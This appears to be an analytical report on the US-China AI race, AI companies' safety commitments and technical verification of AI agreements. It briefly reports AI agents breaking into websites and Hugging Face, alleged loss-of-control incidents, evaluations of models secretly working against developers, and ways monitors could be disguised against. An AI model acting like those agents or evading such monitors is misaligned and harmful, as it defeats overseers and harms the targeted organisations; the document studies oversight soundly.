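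Defence companies also used the argument. Palantir and Scale AI, a company that prepares data for AI systems, pushed for more military spending on AI to counter China. The Defense Department's annual request for AI funding rose from about $800 million in 2021 to $1.8 billion in 2024, and both companies won large contracts. In 2021 a national commission chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, called for a fivefold increase in military AI spending and tighter export controls on chipmaking equipment. The Biden administration imposed sweeping export controls the next year. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in 2024 that "the free world's very survival is at stake", and soon afterwards launched a hedge fund that now reportedly manages more than $1.5 billion. The day after Trump's inauguration in 2025, Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, bought a full-page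 newspaper advertisement telling him that "America Must Win the AI War".

Schmidt and Wang wrote *Superintelligence Strategy* with Dan Hendrycks two months later. The best-known proposal for deterring a race for superintelligence therefore comes partly from two men who had helped persuade Americans that their country was in a race with China. This doesn't make the proposal wrong, and people can sincerely fear a race they also want to win. By November 2026 Wang, now Meta's chief AI officer, was warning that people might lose control of a superintelligence.

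In separate work quoted by Rendall and colleagues, Ó hÉigeartaigh concludes that the story of China racing to superintelligence for lasting dominance is "almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". Rendall and colleagues compare this with past exaggerations of foreign threats by groups that had inside knowledge and stood to gain. But a claim can be true even if the people making it have a motive to exaggerate, and the Transformer article accepts that some who believe in the race have legitimate concerns.

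Those who think the race is real also have evidence. The American Enterprise Institute, a think tank that opposes a moratorium on superintelligence, has pointed to Eddie Wu, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba. Roussel and colleagues report that Wu announced a roadmap towards superintelligence backed by over $53 billion in investments. Bessent says that "dangerous" Chinese models are already being used in cyberattacks, and that the best defence is for American companies to stay ahead. A race could also develop without a decision by China's leaders if Chinese companies came close to superintelligence while competing for customers.

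However, treating Alibaba's roadmap as Chinese policy requires the same leap Chinese military researchers made with DeepMind. Wu's announcement is good evidence of what Alibaba wants investors and customers to think it will build, but much weaker evidence of what Xi wants. The two camps are also partly arguing about different things, since Chinese companies could be competing hard over chips, software and customers even if their government has no plan to dominate the world with superintelligence.

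The story of a race could become true even if it was false at first. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel compelled to race if the idea takes hold, because Chinese leaders can read about it in American newspapers. Baliga and Sjöström's model shows that a little suspicion might be enough to cause this.

### One agreement, two vocabularies

The US and China held their first talks on AI in September 2026 as part of wider trade negotiations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, a Taiwanese report, says that Bessent and the Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng led them. During Xi's state visit to Washington later that month, he and Trump agreed to continue the talks in November and to set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The two governments described this agreement in different words.

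Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) described a dialogue on artificial intelligence covering "risks and benefits". The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" (Berkowitz, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, 2026) and claimed that both leaders had agreed to use that term (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026). The difference in wording continued after the leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November.

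| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
| Subject of the talks | "Super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Human control, as discussed in November | Humans must take part in military decisions | AI must remain "under human control" |

Trump's officials use "super intelligence", or "SI", for AI in general, so the American name does not mean that the two countries had agreed to negotiate over AI that far exceeds human abilities. A Chinese analyst who didn't know this might conclude that the US government thought superintelligence was close, and an American who trusted the White House account might conclude that Xi thought so too.

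The two accounts were similar apart from the name, according to The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*. The two sides' hopes for November also overlapped. Bessent wanted to compare ways of testing advanced models before release and to prevent misunderstandings. Yuyuan Tantian called for shared definitions of serious risks, and for rules on which incidents each side must report, how quickly, and what should happen if it does not. But Yuyuan Tantian also wanted more countries to have a say, which could be hard to reconcile with Trump's opposition to "globalist regulation".

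Bessent presented an understanding on military AI as one of the main achievements of the Shenzhen meeting. On television the next day, he said the leaders had agreed that humans "should always be involved in any military decisions that SI makes". In the same interview, he described the agreement as a rule that no "major military operation" should begin without human involvement. The first version could cover an AI system choosing each target in a battle, while the second might cover only the decision to start fighting. VOA notes that no written statement from the talks mentions the agreement, so neither government could easily accuse the other of breaking it.

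The dialogue had not yet taken place. UDN gave the date as 27 November, and Gilad Abiri's Caixin column *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), published on the 24th, still described the next round as planned for that month. Abiri suggested that the two sides next discuss what developers must do before releasing a system.

Even a modest channel between governments could prevent the dangerous mistake of treating an intrusion by AI agents as an attack ordered by the other side. After OpenAI's agents hacked into websites, including an Australian government data portal, the researcher Christopher LaRoche asked what would happen if AI agents got into sensitive American or Chinese infrastructure. The government whose agents were responsible would have to convince the other that it had not ordered an attack. A hotline would help only if someone with authority answered it and the other side believed them. Stephen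 Wu, who runs an investment fund, pointed out that the agreement's value depends on how it defines an incident and who staffs each end.

None of this limits what either country may build, and Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution thinks an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. He believes Trump felt free to approve the talks because he was confident that the United States was ahead. That would mean American willingness to talk could disappear if China caught up. In the same week as the summit, the United States also tightened the chip restrictions that hurt China, while offering friendly words that required nothing of the United States. The experiments on how people read signals suggest that the restrictions would make the stronger impression.

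### What surveys can add

Surveys of AI researchers show that many take the danger seriously. In 2023, 2,778 researchers surveyed gave a 50 per cent chance that AI would outperform people at nearly all tasks by 2047. Roussel and colleagues report that between 38 and 51 per cent saw at least a one-in-ten chance of a catastrophic outcome, though typical estimates for human extinction were nearer 5 per cent. These answers are three years old, and Rendall and colleagues note that forecast dates for AGI have moved much closer in recent years.

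Many members of the American public are worried too. Roussel and colleagues cite the following polls:

| Poll | Finding |
|---|---|
| YouGov, 2023 | 43 per cent were at least somewhat concerned that AI would cause human extinction |
| Reuters/Ipsos, 2023 | 61 per cent thought AI posed risks to humanity |
| Future of Life Institute, 2025 | 64 per cent thought nobody should develop superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe and controllable |

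Roussel and colleagues combine such polls with expert warnings and government action to argue that people increasingly see uncontrolled AI as harmful, which would make a mutual pause more likely in their model. The polls show widespread concern, but they don't show that it is growing, because each asked a different question. The Future of Life Institute also campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, and two of the paper's seven authors work there. Even someone who strongly favours an American lead could agree that superintelligence should be shown to be safe before it is built.

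Public opinion is also a poor guide to what leaders believe. A president receives secret briefings and may weigh the dangers differently from voters, and voters who tell a pollster they want a pause may choose a candidate for other reasons. Roussel and colleagues count Biden's 2023 order requiring developers to share safety test results as a sign that concern was influencing policy. Trump revoked the order on his first day in office, though nothing in the polls suggests that Americans had stopped worrying. Polls of Americans also don't measure what Chinese citizens think or how much their views influence Xi.

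Public opinion could still constrain policy. If most voters support a pause, a president who promised one would find it harder to break that promise, and Chinese leaders would have more reason to trust it. Some politicians already want stronger measures than voters favor in polls. Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari, for example, has called for a pause on advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. But her views would be a poor guide for Chinese officials trying to predict American policy, since the president disagrees with her.

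### Reading minds from documents

People choose their words for an audience. Trump speaks to American voters, Bessent to a television audience that includes investors, and Xi to other governments as well as his own party. Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that Bessent said shortly before the Shenzhen summit that the US and China should "harbor no illusions" about their differences on AI. He may have been warning China, or reassuring Americans who thought he was conceding too much.

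Leaders may also mislead on purpose. A government secretly racing to superintelligence would have good reason to talk about responsible applications, because this might keep its rivals calm. Peaceful statements are therefore weak evidence of peaceful aims. Suppose an American analyst sees a 30 per cent chance that China is secretly racing. She thinks China would talk mainly about applications 90 per cent of the time if it were not racing, and 70 per cent of the time if it were. Hearing such talk should lower her estimate only to 25 per cent.

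Actions can reveal more than talk when they would set back a government that was hiding its aims. Suppose the analyst then learns that Chinese companies have left most of their permitted chip purchases unmade. If she thinks this is 60 per cent likely when China is not racing but only 20 per cent likely when it is, her estimate that China is racing should fall to 10 per cent, provided this evidence is independent of the talk. That is below the 20 per cent tipping point in the first example of racing and holding back, whereas the talk alone would have left her estimate above it. She would still have to rule out other reasons for the missing orders, such as chips rented abroad.

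Asking what "China" or "the United States" believes can also be misleading, because officials within each country may disagree. Bessent voiced disagreement with Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick over chip restrictions before insisting that everyone would follow the president's instructions. Roussel and colleagues acknowledge that their model leaves out such contests within countries, including the effect of American elections every four years. Outsiders can see less of the arguments among Chinese officials, so they may assume there are none.

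Translation adds to the problem. The Chinese account of the Shenzhen summit described a "constructive relationship of strategic stability". American nuclear strategists usually use "strategic stability" to mean that neither side could gain by striking first. In the Chinese account it describes relations between the two countries in general, so an American might think China had offered something much more specific than it had.

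Analysts may find it hardest to stop assuming that the other side reasons as they do. Aschenbrenner predicted that the Chinese Communist Party would "wake up" to AGI, as though anyone who understood the technology must agree with him. Chinese leaders may have considered the same arguments and found them unconvincing, or decided that spreading AI through the economy matters more. Chinese analysts could make a similar mistake by treating an American company's ambitions as an order from the president. In both cases, analysts fill gaps in the evidence with their own reasoning, and may then take the other side's silence as agreement.

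## The record of AI developers' safety commitments

A leader's statement that AI must stay under human control is too vague for anyone to check. Some AI companies have been more specific, saying what they would do if a model became dangerous or which outsiders they would let inspect it, and the time to act on several of those promises has now come. A rival or a government can learn more or less from such a promise depending on what the company would lose by breaking it and who would notice. A promise may also change how competitors behave, but this is hard to establish because the same events often affect every company at once.

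### Safety measures as signals

In 2023 Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner argued in *Decoding Intentions*, a report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, that governments and companies could use costly signals to show what they intend to do with AI. One of their examples was Anthropic's decision to delay releasing its chatbot Claude until another company had released a similar product. Anthropic gave up the chance to be first, whereas OpenAI gave up little when it published a document about the risks of its GPT-4 model. Toner was a member of OpenAI's board at the time.

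Outsiders can't easily tell whether a company is delaying a release by choice or because its product isn't ready. Imbrie and his co-authors accepted that signals can be noisy and confuse some audiences, and that openness can conflict with security. For example, a company that proved how well it guards its models might help a thief. CSET also notes that companies may have different motives from the states they are based in, so Chinese leaders would learn little about what the US government would do with a lead in AI, even from a convincing signal by Anthropic.

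### Promises triggered by what a model can do

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, which consists largely of conditional commitments. If a model could do some dangerous thing, the company would put stronger safeguards in place before going further. In the version that took effect in May 2025, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), one threshold was the ability to significantly help people with basic technical training to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic promised to respond in stages:

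1. It would test its models regularly. If it could not show that a model was well below the threshold, it would treat the model as having crossed it.
2. It would then apply a stricter standard called ASL-3, which covered both misuse by customers and theft of the model's weights.
3. If it could not meet that standard at once, it would use temporary measures that gave the same protection.
4. If it could not do that either, it would withdraw the model or delete its weights. It would also pause training of any model at least as capable until the security standard was in place.

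This kind of promise is easier for a company to make than a promise to stop now, because the company gives up nothing until a model reaches the threshold. The threshold works like a red line the company draws for itself, so it has the same weaknesses as other red lines if nobody can tell when a model has crossed it.

Anthropic carried out at least one of these commitments in May 2025, when it applied ASL-3 safeguards to the relevant models. Anthropic (2026) says the policy led it to build better filters against questions about dangerous weapons. The company expected the security standard to occupy roughly 5 to 10 per cent of its employees. That is a substantial continuing cost, but even a company that cared only about profit would want to stop thieves from copying its models.

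In the same month, however, Anthropic narrowed the standard. The changelog in a later version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* records that ASL-3 security no longer had to protect against sophisticated insiders, or against any insiders working for a foreign state. Anthropic reasoned that few employees could steal a model, and that the danger came mainly from many users getting around its safeguards. It may have been right, but an outsider could not tell whether the company had reassessed the risk or had found the original standard too hard to meet in time.

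Anthropic also decides for itself whether a model has crossed the threshold, and found this harder than it had expected. Its models pass most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue that the risk is low, but passing those tests is not strong evidence that the risk is high. It supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and such trials take so long that more powerful models are available by the end. Anthropic says it applied the safeguards when it was unsure. But the researchers Sophie Williams and Jonas Freund explain that the policy also gave it a reason to do the opposite, because declaring that a model had crossed a higher threshold would have committed the company to very expensive safeguards or even a pause (Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*).

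Few outsiders could have detected a breach of Anthropic's safety commitments. Employees could report one anonymously, and the company promised to hire a third party about once a year to check whether it had followed its main procedures, but not whether the resulting decisions were safe.

### What an escape clause does to a promise

Anthropic's promise to pause always had an exception, and Williams and Freund trace how it grew. In 2023 the company could loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", for example if a reckless developer seemed about to cause a global catastrophe and AI could help to stop it. From 2024 it could also lower its requirements if another developer passed one of Anthropic's thresholds, or was about to, without equivalent safeguards. Anthropic would then have to acknowledge the overall danger from AI and press the US government to regulate it.

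The April 2025 version of OpenAI's equivalent policy, the Preparedness Framework, had a similar exception. A model with "High" capability in a dangerous field needed safeguards before release, and one with "Critical" capability needed them during development too. But OpenAI could adjust these requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to confirm first that the risk had changed, to announce the adjustment publicly, and to keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

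The two clauses have different triggers. Outsiders can usually see whether a company has released a system, but they can't easily tell whether a rival is "on track to imminently pass" a threshold, as Anthropic's clause put it. They would therefore have had more trouble judging whether Anthropic was using its exception honestly.

An invented example shows what such a clause does. Suppose two kinds of company are deciding whether to promise to pause when a model crosses a threshold without safeguards, which is certain to happen. A careful company would lose 50 if it paused alone, but only 10 if its rivals paused too. A reckless company would lose 80 by pausing in either case. Either kind gains 55 from being trusted and loses 60 if it breaks the promise.

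Without an escape clause, the careful company makes the promise and keeps it, because the trust is worth more than what the company would lose by pausing, even alone. The reckless company would break the promise rather than pause, but it would then lose 60 to gain 55, so it never promises. Anyone can therefore tell the two apart by whether they promise.

The promise could also include a clause that excuses the company if any rival carries on. If there are four rivals and each has an 80 per cent chance of pausing, there is a 59 per cent chance that at least one will not. The reckless company would then expect to lose only about 25 by making a promise it doesn't mean to keep, so it would promise too. The careful company would also benefit, because it would never have to pause alone. The clause would make the promise easier to keep, but outsiders could no longer use the promise to tell a careful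 company from a reckless one.

The clause does less damage if the penalty for breaking the promise is small. If the penalty were 30 instead of 60, even the careful company would break an unconditional promise when its rivals carried on, so it would act the same way with or without the clause.

### What Anthropic changed in February 2026

Version 3.0 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) dropped the pledge not to train or deploy dangerous models without adequate safeguards. It explains that if one developer pauses while others continue, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the one that paused can no longer do useful safety research. Anthropic said this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely. The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from recommendations for the whole industry, which Anthropic says it cannot commit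 to following alone. Security strong enough to stop theft by a state was a company commitment and is now an industry recommendation. Anthropic kept its existing ASL-3 protections.

| Situation | Version of May 2025 | Version of July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards are not ready for a more dangerous model | Pause training, and withdraw the model if temporary measures fail | No general duty to pause, but Anthropic must publish its assessment of the risks and benefits |
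| Anthropic clearly leads | The same rule applies | Delay until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| All close rivals have strong safeguards | The same rule applies | Match or exceed them, and delay if necessary |
| A rival goes ahead without safeguards | Anthropic may lower its own requirements | Anthropic has no duty to delay |

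Anthropic's old and new policies both depend on what rivals do. According to Williams and Freund, the company used to begin with strong safeguards and could weaken them if others had none, whereas it now begins with weaker ones and will strengthen them if others do or if it has a clear lead. Two companies that both followed the old rule would stay careful until one saw that the other wasn't. If both followed the new rule, each could wait for evidence that the other was being careful, and neither might ever strengthen its safeguards, even if both would have preferred to.

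Anthropic will match its rivals' caution only if it has "strong evidence" that all of them can show their highly capable models are safe, so one careless or secretive competitor would free it from that commitment. Its other promise to delay applies only while it has clear evidence that nobody else will soon build a highly capable model. The new policy would therefore restrain Anthropic mainly when it is far ahead, which is when the model of Emery-Xu and colleagues predicts caution anyway. However, under the policy, Anthropic would also strongly consider pausing in other circumstances.

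In exchange, Anthropic accepted more scrutiny. Every three to six months it must publish a report on the risks of its models and explain why it believes the benefits justify them. If an important part of its case is that other companies' models are dangerous anyway, its board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body, must approve the report. Anthropic must also get an external review if a model can greatly accelerate AI research and the company has cut important information from the public report. In July 2026 it clarified that a model would not cross this threshold if AI progress stayed at its usual speed, even if progress would have been dramatically slower without AI's help. It reasoned that such progress might continue at the same rate. But AI could then be doing a large share of the company's research before the external review became compulsory.

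Williams and Freund disliked the update at first, partly because a pause would have been a credible signal that Anthropic took the danger seriously. They later viewed it more favourably because they had already doubted that Anthropic would pause, and they thought it better for the company to be honest about this than to maintain a promise it would not fulfil. In terms of the invented example, they believed the penalty was nearer 30 than 60. If they were right, rivals lost little protection when Anthropic changed its policy, but also learned that the earlier promise had been worth less than it seemed.

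The change also shows that a company can get out of a commitment by revising it instead of violating it. Anthropic's rules allowed its chief executive and the officer responsible for the policy to propose changes for the board to approve. The company issued nine versions of the policy in less than three years. Some changes strengthened it, such as one in April 2026 that gave the Trust the power to request outside reviews. But anyone relying on such a commitment has to consider whether it will still be in force when the threshold is reached. According to Williams and Freund, some people trust Anthropic's commitments less as a result, though that is probably a smaller penalty than the company would have faced for openly violating them.

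### Whether companies copied the promises, and kept them

Anthropic hoped to start a "race to the top", in which companies compete to have better safeguards. It says OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar policies within a few months of its own, and Williams and Freund count eleven other companies that have done so since. This is some evidence that one company's commitments can influence its rivals. But governments were also asking for such commitments, and secured a set of them at a 2024 summit in Seoul, so some of these companies might have written a policy even if Anthropic had not.

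Publishing a policy is also much easier than following it. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) examined an earlier set of promises. Sixteen companies had agreed to eight commitments that the Biden administration drew up in 2023, including testing models before release and protecting model weights. The researchers split the commitments into 30 indicators and gave a company one point for each indicator if documents it had published by the end of 2024 showed that it had done what it promised.

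| Measure | Score |
|---|---|
| Average of all 16 companies | 53% |
| Highest, OpenAI | 83% |
| Lowest, Apple | 13% |
| Average on protecting model weights | 17% |

Eleven companies, including Meta and Nvidia, scored zero on protecting model weights. Some of them mostly don't develop their own models, so the commitment suited them poorly. Companies also have good reasons to keep security measures secret, and with one exception the commitments did not require them to publish evidence. A zero therefore means only that the public could not tell whether the company had kept its commitment.

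For the same reason, a high score might reflect good publicity as much as good conduct. Wang and colleagues also could not show what the companies would have done without the commitments. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group, had the six highest scores, but these were mostly the leading developers, which had other reasons to test their models and write about the tests. The study is strongest as a criticism of how the White House designed the commitments, which were vague, applied the same terms to very different businesses, and included no way to check compliance.

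### The promise to let outsiders in

OpenAI and Anthropic both paused some of their training in 2026. Rivals learn more from a pause than from a pledge, because a company cannot get the lost time back. But a company might pause to fix a fault that threatened its own business, so a rival could not infer from the pause alone that the company would hold back again.

The two companies' promises of September 2026 are a better test, because both made similar offers on the same day and then had to deliver. On 12 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called on the industry to slow the pace of AI progress (Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*). His first step was to place independent evaluators inside AI companies. Sam Altman of OpenAI pledged to match him and said that evaluators would have "employee-like access". Within a week, more than 100 researchers and heads of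 organisations had signed an open letter on what would make such an arrangement believable (AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026)). Among other things, they wanted evaluators to have full editorial control, no other significant business with the company, and no payment that depended on their findings.

Amodei and Altman gave up almost nothing by making their pledges, but carrying them out meant giving up some control. Reuters reported that their companies had both sought significant power over what evaluators could publish, because they feared for their trade secrets (NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*). Anthropic became more flexible as the talks went on. On 15 October it announced that six people from METR, a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, had company computers, office space and roughly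 the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot see customer data, legally privileged information or details of how the models are built. Anthropic can require narrow cuts to what METR publishes but cannot veto its conclusions, and METR can publicly object to the cuts. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names two other evaluators, SecureBio and Accenture, though these partnerships are at an early stage and give less access.

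Anthropic compares the arrangement to regulators placing examiners inside large banks, but admits that the parallel is imperfect. One difference is that Anthropic chose METR, while a bank cannot choose its regulator.

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter about AI, collected the terms in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, which is the main source for the table.

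| Assessor | Task | An important limit |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people spend four months checking whether models could secretly work against their developers | It can publish what employees say only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently |
| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards | The scope is narrower than METR had proposed |
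| Transluce | Spend six weeks examining the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | It cannot publish results about models used only inside the company |
| Goodfire | Study the inner workings of models during training | The findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers |

The four assessors can see much less than an employee can. Sydney Von Arx, who founded an AI safety research group, told NPR that none of them can read OpenAI's internal messages and that only two seem able to speak to its staff (Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026)). Apollo's assessors must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone it has not approved in advance. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.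 Mowshowitz notes that none of the four assessments examines whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. METR's agreement with Anthropic does let METR report on Anthropic's practices.

The agreements still improve on what came before. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July, three outside researchers spent a total of six days at OpenAI investigating. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgment they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's (Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026)). Mother Jones is one of the harshest critics of the new arrangement, and its parent organisation is suing OpenAI.

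Outsiders could check this promise within weeks, unlike most of those that Wang and colleagues scored, partly because OpenAI let the assessors describe the limits of their work. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to do so an essential part of the agreement. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said publicly that the company was retreating from Altman's pledge. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been OpenAI's technical contact for two of the outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. So far OpenAI has apparently preferred this criticism to granting full access. This suggests that a chief executive's public promise, on its own, only weakly constrains a company, though later phases could still bring OpenAI closer to what Altman promised.

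Anthropic's pledge may have caused OpenAI's, since Altman responded the same day and referred to the same idea. But the Hugging Face attack had already put OpenAI under heavy pressure, and it might have admitted evaluators anyway. No comparable company faced the same pressure without a rival's example, so we cannot isolate the pledge's effect. By late November, OpenAI had made a similar pledge but had not offered terms as good as Anthropic's, so any race to the top had not yet produced similar conduct.

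A third promise makes the causes even harder to separate. In late September Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators. The Accord is voluntary, and no court can enforce it. OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the Accord (ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*), and Mowshowitz thinks that is plausible. He also notes that the company's announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. The four agreements can therefore satisfy a loosely worded promise while falling short of a specific one, which gives companies good reason to prefer loosely worded promises.

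Google and Meta have made the looser promise. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, also publicly supported embedded evaluators in September. But Kumari reports in *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* that much of the industry's safety testing still took place inside the companies in November. A rival could learn more about Google from the access Google eventually gives an evaluator than from its signature on the Accord.

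### Laws that tie a company's hands

Legislation can tie a company's hands, in the sense described in the section on signalling, more firmly than a voluntary policy that the company can rewrite. California, New York and the European Union have begun to require leading developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. Williams and Freund say that voluntary policies like Anthropic's served as a foundation for these rules.

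The EU's AI Act allows fines on providers of general-purpose models of up to 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. California's law allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation, which can include a developer's failure to follow its own published framework. For a company with $50 billion in annual revenue, the European maximum would be $1.5 billion, or 1,500 times the Californian one. Because the European maximum rises with revenue, it partly answers the power-shift problem that Patell and Guest identified, in which a penalty that hurts an actor today means little once AI has made that actor far richer. Even so, 3 per cent of a year's revenue might not deter a company that expected to win a race to superintelligence.

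A law that enforces a company's written commitments also gives the company a reason to write fewer of them. Anthropic addresses its legal duties in a separate document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, and says its Responsible Scaling Policy is not designed to cover all its obligations. Readers therefore have to check both documents to learn which of Anthropic's promises a government could enforce.

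Laws also differ from pledges because they can bind rivals. In the earlier example, the careful company lost 50 by pausing alone but only 10 by pausing with everyone else. If a law made all its competitors pause too, the penalty would need to be only a little more than 10 for the careful company to comply, though the reckless company would still need one above 80. If the law bound only the careful company, the penalty would have to exceed 50, and the company would have a strong reason to lobby against the law or move. Anthropic cites this collective-action problem as its reason for abandoning unilateral promises, and Williams and Freund conclude that, by the same reasoning, Anthropic should push harder for regulation.

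A penalty deters only if someone can detect a breach. Illinois will require audits starting in 2028, which should make it harder for developers to be the only judges of their own conduct. Until then, enforcement may depend on failures that become public. ITPro reports that California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and that the state's attorney general alleged the Hugging Face attack was one of 80 incidents showing a loss of control. If the state wins, other developers will have more reason to prevent such incidents, but they may also become more reluctant to let evaluators publish findings that a prosecutor could use.

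No law or pledge yet binds every serious competitor. Anthropic's policy binds only Anthropic, and the Accord covers six American companies. The EU's rules apply to any American or Chinese company that offers its models in Europe, but a developer could stay out of that market, and the AI Act does not cover systems built solely for military purposes. A government that feared a rival's secret military project would therefore learn almost nothing from the rival's companies obeying European law.

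## Technical studies of verification: what a rival could check

Verification would let a government check what its rival is doing instead of relying on pledges and laws. This would raise two terms in the earlier deterrence calculation. A challenger that expects others to notice a violation has more reason to expect a response (*p*). It also has less to fear from holding back (*S*), because it can see that its rival is holding back too. In one of the race examples, a state would pause only if it was at least 80 per cent sure that its rival would too. Repeated inspections might create that much confidence, which a speech could hardly do.

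However, inspectors can only visit places they know about, and they can only see what a government is doing now. A new leader could expel them and start building, so Patell and Guest's type-shift problem remains.

### Two things a rival has to believe

A state relying on an agreement has to believe that the AI work its rival has declared obeys the rules, and that the rival is doing no other work in secret. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a RAND working paper, divide each belief in two:

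- Declared work: the rival really did what it declared, for example training a certain model on certain data, and the result meets the rules, such as passing an agreed safety test.
- Undeclared work: the rival's known data centres are not doing secret work on the side, and it has no hidden data centres.

A rival that cheats will choose the route with the lowest chance of detection. If inspectors would detect 95 per cent of secret work in known data centres but find only 30 per cent of hidden data centres, it will hide a data centre, and the system will have only a 30 per cent chance of catching the rival.

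Baker and colleagues describe six largely independent layers of verification, each of which could in principle cover all four points, and several weaker methods that could support them. They consider only projects that use thousands of advanced chips for several months, so smaller projects might escape verification. The table groups the main methods and draws mostly on their assessment.

| Method | What it could expose | Readiness |
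|---|---|---|
| Security features inside AI chips | Only test results if they work, but possibly models and code if they fail | Limited versions exist, probably not secure enough |
| Devices that record data traffic | Models and users' data, unless the device restricts what leaves | Detailed designs |
| Power sensors, with re-running of declared work | The type of work, and the model itself if the re-running is not secure | Tests on single chips |
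| Chip tracking and site inspections | Locations and owners of data centres | Long used for nuclear material, but not for AI chips |
| Satellite images | Location and size of visible sites | Available now |
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Whatever staff know, unless both sides limit the questions | Possible at short notice |
| National intelligence | Potentially anything | Available now |

### Checks at known data centres

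An AI chip could help record the computations it runs. A feature called secure boot ensures that a chip runs only approved system software. That software could then sign a certificate stating which code and data produced a model. A related feature, Confidential Computing, could let a verifier test a model without seeing it, while preventing the owner from seeing or altering the test. The UK AI Security Institute has piloted confidential safety tests with Anthropic and the organisation OpenMined.

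This layer gives the closest view of a chip's work, but the state under suspicion controls the chips and may have made them. Baker and colleagues cite Intel's count of 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in Intel's and AMD's versions of these features. Manufacturers usually cannot repair hardware flaws in a finished chip, and replacing four million chips at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion.

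Separate devices would avoid the need to trust the chips. Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, designed one for the cables between a data centre and the outside world. It would be part of the following process:

1. The device computes a hash of all the data that passes through it. A hash is a short fingerprint that changes if anyone alters the data.
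2. The verifier receives only the hashes, and the owner stores the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random and demands the data behind them.
4. The owner sends that data to a secure facility, which checks whether the declared work would have produced it without showing it to the verifier.

An owner could still do secret work inside the data centre, but would struggle to get the results out through the monitored cables. If the owner had misreported one record in a thousand, 3,200 random checks would have a 96 per cent chance of finding at least one false record, however much data had passed through the cables.

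The device has been specified but not yet built. Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration version of it to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. In a separate research note, *The Fundamentals and Feasibility of Secure Network Taps*, Cankaya puts the initial cost of such monitoring below 0.01 per cent of the data centre's cost, or less than $1 million for a $10 billion site. Devices on the much busier connections between chips would reveal more about the work, but the strongest versions would require manufacturers to redesign the hardware around the chips.

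Another approach is to restrict the traffic between chips, so that they can answer users' questions but cannot train a large model together. *De-risking Interconnect Limits for AI Verification* describes experiments in which such limits distinguished the two kinds of work. The engineering firm Amodo has built a prototype that limits traffic at the level of a server tray.

Electricity use offers a further check. For *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) clamped a current probe to the power supply of one AI chip and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. A program trained only on recordings of permitted work flagged at least 99.9 per cent of the five-second stretches that contained forbidden training. When run continuously, it detected all 188 bursts of training hidden among permitted work, with a median delay of three seconds, and raised one false alarm in 8.8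 hours.

Even that rate could be a problem in a large data centre. If each of 10,000 chips raised a false alarm every 8.8 hours, inspectors would face about 1,100 an hour. They could ignore isolated alarms, since a large training run would set off many sensors at once. But an experiment on one chip cannot show how often false alarms would coincide. Kimpson's chip was also running a very small model, with 168 million parameters.

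Kimpson summarises two other 2026 studies, one by Gargiulo and Kulp and one by Rahman and Tajdari. The programs in those studies learned from examples of both permitted and forbidden work and were 97 and 98 per cent accurate. An owner determined to deceive the monitor might still succeed, because detection in those studies fell as low as 43 per cent against some disguises, and Kimpson's monitor could fail without any sign.

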